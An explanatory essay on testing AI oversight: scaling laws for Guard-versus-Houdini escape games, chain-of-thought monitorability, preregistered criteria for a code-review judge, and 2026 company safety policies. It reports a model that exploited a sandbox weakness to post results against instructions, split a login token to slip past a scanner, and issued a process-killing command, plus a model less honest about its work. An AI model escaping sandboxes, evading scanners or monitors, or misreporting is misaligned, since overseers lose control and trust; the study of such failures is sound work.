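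Finally, the test can become outdated. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. A model could behave differently in such a test without planning to deceive, for example because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In one study, models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. An outdated test can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is.

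### When the overseen model gets stronger

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the chance of successful oversight depends on the abilities of both sides. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" oversees a "Houdini" that tries to defeat it. Each model got a separate Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each role. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

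1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

This is 50% when the ratings are equal, 24% when the Houdini is 200 points ahead and 9% when it is 400 points ahead.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. If overseers gain more from general ability than their opponents do, oversight gets easier as both sides improve.

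| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | Both roles improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side of a debate | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | Both roles improved, attackers faster | 10.0% |
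| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Overseers improved, the AI barely did | 9.4% |

The last column assumes the best available chain of overseers, which starts with a trusted model and has each model oversee a somewhat stronger one. Success generally fell as the gap widened. The result for debate is close to the 50% that a judge would get by guessing. All four figures are extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models in the experiments were only 274 points apart.

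The success rates are also only indirect evidence about non-scheming models. Engels and colleagues instructed the Houdinis to defeat the overseer, whereas a non-scheming model does not search for its overseer's weaknesses. The rates are therefore probably much too pessimistic for ordinary mistakes. The large differences between the four games are more useful, because they show that a laboratory can't assume its judge will become outdated at the same speed on every task.

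Using each approved judge to label the test for the next one is risky. If each of five approvals in such a chain has an independent 90% chance of being sound, there is only a 59% chance that all five are. Fresh labels from experts or reliable tests would stop one judge's mistakes from passing to the next.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured.

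In one case, the staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them to GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. Their good behaviour therefore depended partly on their lack of persistence, and was weak evidence that the sandbox would contain a more persistent model.

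In another case, a scanner blocked the model because it detected a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and had its program rejoin them when it ran. The model explained this to the user, so it was not scheming, but a judge that looked at one action at a time might have approved every step. A low error rate on single actions would not have shown how well the judge could assess a whole session.

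OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reads whole sessions. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to failures like these, so the replay was not a held-out test. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It timed out before doing any harm, which was partly luck. OpenAI restored only limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks. That seems right for a new model, since monitored use revealed failures that the older tests had not.

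### Reasoning that became less informative

An overseer can also get worse while the policy's behaviour improves. Many overseers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* noted that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only actions and answers, but that researchers feared changes in training could make it less reliable.

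In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that 13 models rarely followed instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. None complied more than 15.4% of the time, which suggested that they would also struggle to hide things in their reasoning. One model's ability to control its reasoning fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. OpenAI cautioned that it did not know whether this ability would stay low as models improved.

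In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra could control its reasoning significantly better than earlier models, and that this ability grew during reinforcement learning. Extrapolating the March trend would have led to the opposite prediction.

Tests in which nobody pushed Astra to evade its monitor are more relevant to a non-scheming model. In these tests, monitors that read the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* defines the score as the share of bad cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

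The main cause was that Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. A model can write less simply because it no longer needs to write out each step. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at greater length, but not on every task. In one set of health questions, a deliberate change to the question shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave unrelated grounds for them in its reasoning. Monitors that saw only actions scored higher on Astra than on Sol. One change of policy can therefore make one overseer worse and another better, so the laboratory has to retest the one it uses.

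Astra also seemed to behave better. In simulations of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. These counts depend on how much the monitor detects, but missed violations would explain the whole difference only if it caught less than half as large a share of Astra's violations as of Sol's. That seems unlikely for acts such as deleting data, which are often visible without reading the model's reasoning.

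OpenAI promises not to accept further decline in monitorability beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card does not state the limit. Later evidence suggests that the problem will continue:

- Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better base models can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase control over it. These are imperfect indicators, but the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning.
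- Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties UK AISI tracks are weakening, some faster than it expected.
- The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's successor was better still at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that within a year, monitoring of written reasoning will very probably no longer be able to do its present job. This is only one critic's forecast, but a laboratory that relies on such monitoring should not assume that an old result will hold for a year.

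### Events that void a finding

Some events should end a finding of adequacy automatically.

| Event | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain or replace the policy | Measure the judge's errors on the new policy's outputs |
| The judge's model, prompt or inputs change | Compare the old and new versions on the same labelled outputs |
| Tasks become longer than any in the test, or the policy gets new tools | Begin with limited use and check whole sessions |
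| Users bring a new kind of work | Label a separate sample of it |
| A serious failure gets past the judge | Suspend the affected use and search for similar failures |

Voiding a finding means that the old test no longer justifies relying on the judge, though the judge may still be good. Models and prompts may change so often that the staff would always be testing. They could reduce the burden by accepting a quick retest for work they can undo, and sending irreversible actions to a person until they finish a full retest.

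These rules miss changes that nobody announces. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have updated some of the models during the two months of experiments. Users' habits can also change gradually. Experts therefore need to keep checking a random sample of approved work even when nothing seems to have changed.

### Noticing a rise from 1% to 2%

Suppose the staff expect 1% of approved programs to be broken, and experts check 1,000 random approvals each month. If the staff are right, the experts would find 10 broken programs on average, but 7 or 14 would not be surprising. If the true rate doubled to 2%, they would find 20 on average. The staff have to choose how many broken programs should set off an alarm.

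| | Alarm at 16 or more | Alarm at 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm in one month | 5% | 0.3% |
| Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | 45% | 4% |
| Chance of noticing the doubling within one month | 85% | 53% |
| Chance of noticing it within two months | 98% | 78% |

The staff therefore need roughly 1,000 audited cases to have a good chance of noticing the rise. At 15 minutes each, that is 250 hours of expert time. A laboratory that could check only 100 programs a month would need ten months, and might have replaced the policy by then. Large rises are much easier to notice. With only 60 cases and an alarm that goes off at three broken programs, the staff would notice a jump from 1% to 10% about 95% of the time, with a 2% chance of a false alarm.

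An alarm is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the judge is unacceptable. If the use allows up to 3% of approved programs to be broken, a judge with 20 broken programs in 1,000 approved still narrowly passes, because the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 2.9%. The expected rate may also have been wrong. If it was estimated from 10 broken programs in 1,000, the true rate could have been from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

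A surprisingly low count also deserves attention. If the true rate is still 1%, the chance of finding three or fewer broken programs in 1,000 is only about 1%. Such a count may mean that the policy or the judge has improved, or that the experts have started to miss broken programs.

### Whether people still understand the work

If 2% of approved programs are broken but the experts recognise only half of those, the audit shows a steady 1% and the alarm probably stays off. The staff can check for this by adding programs with known bugs to the sample. This is harder with AI-produced research, where a serious flaw may lie in how somebody interpreted an experiment.

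Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits in October 2026 to test whether people still understand such research. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment and its conclusions, and question the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those people may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer. Between them, they must explain in depth how the work was designed, what the code does and why they made their main decisions. They must also know the results well. They do not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers generally can't do that yet.

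The auditors give short notice and look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it. After a failure, the laboratory must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the people responsible fix the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. Understanding can also disappear when an expert leaves, so for important systems Bodkin and colleagues would give the remaining staff about two months to regain it.

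If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits for the same chance. These samples are large enough to detect a problem, but not to measure whether it is growing.

Human attention appears to be declining. In public code from 224 organisations, human reviewers made fewer comments per line in mid-2026 than in early 2024. Compared with the overall rate in early 2024, the rate had fallen to 36% for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for other changes. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use, as before. Fewer comments could mean that the code needed less criticism or that automated tools caught problems first, so this is only suggestive evidence of weaker human understanding.

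No laboratory has tried comprehension audits yet, and the standards for grading them are immature. People could also pass an audit and still make bad judgements. For example, a programmer can explain a program well and still miss a bug in its permissions. The audits would therefore have to supplement checks of the work itself.

Bodkin and colleagues do not accept AI review as a substitute for human understanding without a strong safety case for it. A laboratory might reasonably object that an AI judge is the better choice if its measured error rate is lower than that of the human reviewers. But measuring those error rates on new work takes people who can tell good research from bad, so the laboratory would still have to keep up the skills of some of these people.

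## Stating criteria before the results arrive

Suppose the staff have agreed informally that the judge should approve fewer than 5% of broken programs, and in a new test it approves 6%. They argue that 6% is close to 5%, that several of the missed bugs were trivial, and that human reviewers make mistakes too, so they use the judge anyway. Or suppose it approves only 3%, and a colleague who has always distrusted the judge says that the programs were too easy and the limit should have been 1%.

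Any of these arguments could be right, but nobody made them before seeing the result, and probably nobody would have made them if the result had gone the other way. If the staff would accept the judge at either 3% or 6%, and their colleague would reject it at both, the test can't change anyone's mind.

Both sides are changing what counts as success once they know the result. Writing the criterion down first lets everyone see when somebody has changed it, though it doesn't make the criterion a good one.

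### What choosing afterwards does to the odds

If an inadequate method passes a test 5% of the time, the chance that it passes at least one of ten independent tests is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A laboratory that reports only its best attempt can therefore make a bad judge look good without faking anything. Critics can also make a good judge look bad by reporting only its failures. If a good judge passes each test 90% of the time and ten critics each run one test, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

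Suppose the staff think a judge is as likely to be adequate as not, and that an adequate judge passes a test 80% of the time and an inadequate one 5% of the time. If the judge passes a single planned test, they should be about 94% confident that it is adequate. If the pass was the best of ten attempts, they should be only about 71% confident, because nearly every adequate judge and 40% of inadequate ones would pass at least once.

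Analysing the same data in several ways also gives an inadequate judge extra chances to pass. After the results arrive, the staff might decide whether trivial bugs count, whether to drop verdicts the software couldn't read, whether some tasks were too unusual to include, and which of two scores to report. These four choices, with two options each, give 16 ways to analyse the data. The 16 results would be similar, so an inadequate judge's chance of passing is lower than with 16 separate tests, but it is still above 5%. Nobody can calculate that chance exactly without knowing which choices the staff would have made with different data.

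If the staff fix the number of attempts in advance, they can correct for the extra chances to pass. With ten attempts, each test should pass an inadequate judge only 0.5% of the time, which keeps the chance of it passing at least once just under 5%. If the judge may miss at most 1% of broken programs and the test allows no mistakes, each attempt then needs about 530 broken programs instead of about 300.

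### Remedies from science

Researchers in medicine and psychology have dealt with this problem for decades. One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers file a dated plan in a public register before they collect data. The plan specifies what they will measure, which cases they will exclude and how they will analyse the results. They can't change those choices unnoticed as long as someone compares the plan with the final report, but they can still register a bad plan or try the test privately first.

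A registered report goes further by having a journal's reviewers assess the plan before the study begins. The journal also agrees in advance to publish the study whatever the results. Failures are therefore published too, and critics raise their objections while the researchers can still improve the test. The distrustful colleague would find it harder to complain that the programs were too easy after approving the choice of them.

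Sealed test sets, which someone else keeps and runs, stop developers from fitting a method to the answers. Feedback on each attempt can still reveal those answers, as it did for the agents that uncovered labels by changing one prediction at a time. Telling developers only whether they passed is much safer. Suppose each test passes an inadequate judge 5% of the time, and the developers may submit three versions, stopping at the first pass. If all three are inadequate, the chance that one passes is at most 15%, however the developers revise the judge between attempts, because they learn only that the last version failed and can't tailor the next one to particular cases. To keep the total chance below 5%, each test has to be about three times as strict.

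Repeatedly checking incoming data causes a similar problem. Suppose staff compare two equally good judges, check the results after each fifth of the data, and stop as soon as the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. They will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time. Medical researchers avoid this by fixing the number of checks in advance and using a stricter test at each one. With five checks, a 1.6% level each time keeps the total chance of a false finding at 5%. Stopping early because a judge has already made too many mistakes to pass doesn't cause this problem, since it can't create a false pass.

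Finally, someone who didn't build the method can decide whether it passed. Even with a written plan, somebody has to decide whether a bug is real or whether a broken server invalidated part of the test, and the people who built the method have an interest in the answers. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that in November 2026 much AI safety testing still took place inside the companies that develop the models.

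One recent arrangement comes fairly close to a registered report. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. As thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* recounts, Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
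2. Strong evaluations and adversarial testing do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Overseers could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo announced the claims and its plan to publish two reports before it had any results. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These protections are useful, but the claims contain no numbers, so Apollo and OpenAI could later disagree about how much detection is enough. The claims are also mostly about scheming rather than ordinary errors. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

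### A complete criterion for a code-review judge

The laboratory could write the following before testing a new version of its judge. A separate team would hold the test programs and score the results.

| Item | What the staff write down |
|---|---|
| Overseer | Judge version 3, with its current prompt and confidence cut-off. When it abstains, a human reviewer decides |
| Model | Policy version 5, which the staff have separately assessed as not scheming |
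| Training applied | 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on this judge's verdicts before the test, and none afterwards |
| Use | Approved programs go into internal tools without anyone reading them first. Staff can undo every change within a day |
| Tasks | A random sample of real requests for programs of up to 500 lines |
| Ground truth | Two engineers check each program separately without seeing the verdict, and a third settles disagreements. An approved program that they can't settle counts as broken |
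| Largest tolerable error | A false acceptance rate below 5%, with 95% confidence. In practice, at most 20 misses among 600 broken programs |
| Baseline | The usual reviewers check the same 600 programs. The 95% upper limit on how much worse the new procedure does must be below two percentage points |
| Hard-case groups | Programs that change file access, programs that exchange records between two systems, and programs of more than 300 lines. At most 4 misses among 100 broken programs of each kind |
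| False rejections | Below 10% of working programs, with 95% confidence |
| Abstention limit | At most 20% of all programs |
| Expiry | After three months, or at once if the policy, the judge, its prompt or the kind of work changes |

A miss is any broken program that the judge approves, or that the reviewer approves after the judge abstains. Counting both prevents the judge from improving its score by sending hard cases to a reviewer who approves everything.

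The staff also decide in advance what each result will lead to.

| Result | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | At most 20 misses, with every other limit met except possibly those for hard-case groups | The judge may approve programs alone until the finding expires. A group that exceeded its limit still goes to a person, and its programs count as abstentions |
| Fail | 40 or more misses | Human reviewers keep the job. A revised judge needs a fresh sample, and the staff report the failed attempt alongside any later pass |
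| Unclear | Anything else | Human reviewers keep the job while the staff run one repeat with 600 fresh broken programs. The judge needs at most 18 misses and must meet the other limits as before. Otherwise it fails |

The cutoffs of 20 and 40 misses follow from the 5% limit. If the true false acceptance rate were exactly 5%, the judge would miss 30 of 600 broken programs on average. It would miss 20 or fewer only 3.2% of the time, and 40 or more only 4.2% of the time. Either result is therefore fairly strong evidence of which side of the limit the judge is on. A result of 21 to 39 misses is inconclusive.

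The repeat has a stricter limit because it gives the judge another chance. A judge with a true rate of 5% has about a 93% chance of an unclear first result and then a 1.1% chance of 18 or fewer misses. Its total chance of passing is

3.2% + 93% × 1.1% ≈ 4.2%

If the repeat also allowed 20 misses, the total would be 6.2%, and the staff could no longer claim 95% confidence.

The criterion should also give a good judge a reasonable chance of passing. A judge that misses 2.5% of broken programs would meet the main limit on the first test about 92% of the time. A good judge is more likely to exceed a limit by bad luck in the hard-case groups. A judge that misses 2% in each group would meet all three limits only about 85% of the time, so exceeding the limit for one group removes that group from the judge's work instead of failing the judge completely. The laboratory's original judge, which approved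 10% of broken programs, would miss about 60 and almost certainly fail.

The 5% limit has to suit how the programs will be used. If a fifth of programs are broken and the judge refuses 10% of working ones, a false acceptance rate of 5% means about 1.4% of approved programs are broken. Under the earlier cost rule, this is acceptable if approving a broken program is no more than 72 times as bad as refusing a working one. That condition seems plausible for internal tools with an undo button.

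With a fifth of programs broken, engineers would have to check about 3,000 to find 600 broken ones, and the three groups could need another 1,500. If two engineers check each program and each check takes 15 minutes, the test would take 2,250 hours of their time. For a less important use, the staff could accept a looser limit and a smaller test, but they would have to decide that beforehand too.

### What companies committed to in 2026

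AI companies have tried to set at least some conditions in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes early policies that included conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient. Companies could update these policies as they learned more.

Anthropic made a large change of this kind to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

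Anthropic changed the policy publicly, which is much better than quietly ignoring it, and a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But a competitor's progress doesn't affect whether Anthropic's safeguards work, and the same inadequate safeguards could now lead to a pause one month and not the next. In terms of the sample criterion, Anthropic changed what happens after a fail, and a strict error limit does little good if a failure has no fixed consequence.

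OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, reported on 28 September, shows that bad results can stop a release. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview that gives the reasons. The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests because it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes reached for outside tools when this might be unsafe. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

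These reasons don't include a limit that OpenAI had set beforehand, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule stopped the release or executives weighed the results and decided against it. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is also only a relative standard. OpenAI hopes to train new models from the same base. If it gives each of them the same tests until one passes, it should count the attempts.

Also on 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases and argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block a run. They also recommend keeping records of what agents did in write-once storage, so nobody can edit them later.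 Acceptance criteria could be stored the same way. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how a model is later used inside or outside the company.

According to thezvi's outline, the guidelines also include "Dissents (pre-mortems)". In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain what went wrong. A dissent written before a training run records the critics' standards, which limits their ability to change those standards later, too. Dissents are probably most useful when they come from people outside the team that wants to continue. The run also needs approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff, so that more than one level of management has the power to stop a run.

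Two months later, on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a first industry-wide limit on development and a concrete statement of what companies must achieve before they pass it, such as finding a successor to monitoring models' written reasoning. He did not specify the first limit or when it would take effect (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes that developers demonstrate safeguards before each capability threshold and that the first criteria focus on monitorability, but it gives no number and no test that a model would have to pass.

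An opening proposal can reasonably leave the threshold to negotiation. But the companies already have monitorability scores for their own models, and OpenAI's had recently got worse in some tests. If they choose the threshold, they will know which choices their models would fail. An outside body could reduce this problem by proposing a threshold before it sees the companies' latest scores, based on how much harm missed behaviour would do.

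### When an early criterion measures the wrong thing

A criterion written early may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) cautions that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Anthropic also argued, according to Business Standard, that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave as a conversation develops. A company that promised to judge its models by refusal rate on single prompts could keep its promise and still approve a model that stops refusing harmful requests after the fifth message.

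Pachocki's proposal has a similar difficulty. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. For a text of *n* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *P*(token)

where *P*(token) is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear as this number falls to around 0.68–0.70.

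In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, and the sum of −ln *P* is 910 for both. If the first company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,690, their log-perplexities are 910/1,300 = 0.70 and 910/1,690 = 0.54. Under a limit of 0.68, the first company could continue and the second would have to stop, even though their models predict equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this if everyone used the same text.

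Mint's *Explained* reports Pachocki's point that written reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more powerful. Pachocki also suggests using other measurements alongside perplexity, so this problem is a reason to choose the measurements carefully rather than drop the limit.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety-case engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object more broadly to a proposal to turn arguments in AI safety cases into hard standards. A safety case in industries such as nuclear power is supposed to change throughout a system's life, as engineers find new hazards and alter the design. They also warn against "paper safety", where a safety case merely confirms a decision already made. In their view, an aircraft engine is safe because of careful decisions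 throughout its development, not just because it passed its tests.

This is a good reason not to treat one passed test as the whole argument for safety, but it doesn't conflict with fixing the criterion for each test. The staff can revise their wider argument every week, as long as they judge each result by the version they wrote before running that test. A criterion chosen after the result can easily lead to paper safety. Feakins and colleagues include setting an acceptable level of risk among the usual steps of risk management.

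Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases can restrain companies at all. He considers a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would rely on unprincipled judgements. He expects companies to press them to let progress continue, and the auditors to end up approving dangerous work.

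His objection is strongest for models that might scheme or cause a catastrophe, where no available test settles the question. It is weaker for a code-review judge and a non-scheming policy, because engineers can find out which programs were broken. But even there, a criterion won't work if the people who apply it will lose their contract or promotion for reporting a fail. The separate team therefore needs the authority to report a result that the laboratory dislikes.

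### When a published criterion becomes a target

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an essay about an early version of OpenAI's safety policy, warns that companies that treat requirements as check boxes can easily optimise for them and make them worthless. The same could happen to the code-review criterion. If the judge's developers know that the test covers file access, exchanges between systems and long programs, they may improve the judge on those and neglect everything else.

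A criterion is partly meant to be a target. If developers can pass only by making the judge catch more real bugs in fresh, randomly chosen programs, the laboratory should want them to try. The danger is that they could pass without making the judge better at catching bugs. To reduce this risk, the staff can publish the limits, the kinds of task and the consequences but keep the actual programs secret, and they should use new programs for every test.

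The separate team could also add a secret group of hard cases. To prove later that it didn't choose the group after seeing the results, it can publish a hash before the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can produce a different file with the same hash. The team puts the secret group, its error limit and a long random string in a file, publishes the file's hash, and releases the file after the test so that anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. The random string stops the developers from guessing likely groups and checking them against the hash.

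Outsiders can't object in advance to a group they don't know about, so publishing most of the criterion and hiding only one or two groups seems a sensible compromise.

Even a criterion set before the test can be too lenient. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, praised making deployment depend on test results "in a prespecified way", but expressed hope that OpenAI would lower its thresholds. Critics need to argue for lower thresholds before the test, when nobody can adjust them to fit a known result.

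### Revising a criterion without moving the goalposts

Criteria sometimes need to be revised after the results arrive. OpenAI was right to stop using SWE-bench Verified, even though it found the faulty tests by auditing problems that its own model often failed. The reason for a revision should be one that would still hold if the result had been the opposite. A test that rejects working programs is faulty whichever model takes it. Accepting 6% because it is close to a 5% limit doesn't meet this standard, since hardly anyone would have suggested relaxing the limit after a result of 4%.

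Rechecking only the cases that count against the judge would also bias the result. If the judge misses 24 of 600 broken programs, and staff recheck just those 24 and find that 5 actually worked, an unclear result becomes an apparent pass with 19 misses. A fair recheck covers all the labels, or a random sample of them, and the people doing it shouldn't know the judge's verdicts.

The laboratory could adopt these rules for amendments:

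1. Every amendment records the date, the old and new wording, the reason, and which results its authors had already seen.
2. The separate team approves it, if possible without knowing whether it would help or hurt the judge.
3. A faulty test gives no result. Discovering the fault can cancel a fail, but the judge still needs to pass a new test.
4. A looser limit applies only to later tests on fresh programs.
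5. A stricter limit also applies only to later tests, but the staff may suspend the judge immediately if they learn that its mistakes do more harm than they thought.
6. The staff publish what the old result would have been under both versions, and they count every test since the first version as an attempt.

The fifth rule protects a judge's supporters from critics without forcing anyone to accept a danger. Suppose the judge passes, and a month later the staff discover that one kind of missed bug can expose customers' passwords. They should stop using the judge for programs that could contain that kind of bug, but the record should still show that the judge met the 5% limit. They have learned that 5% was too high for that work, so the next criterion should have a lower limit.

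Banning all late changes would be simpler, but it would force the laboratory to act on results that everybody knows are wrong. Allowing changes is also risky, because staff can nearly always find some fault in a test they dislike. If three amendments to a criterion have all helped the judge, the separate team should also look for faults in the test that helped the judge, and probably start again with a new test.
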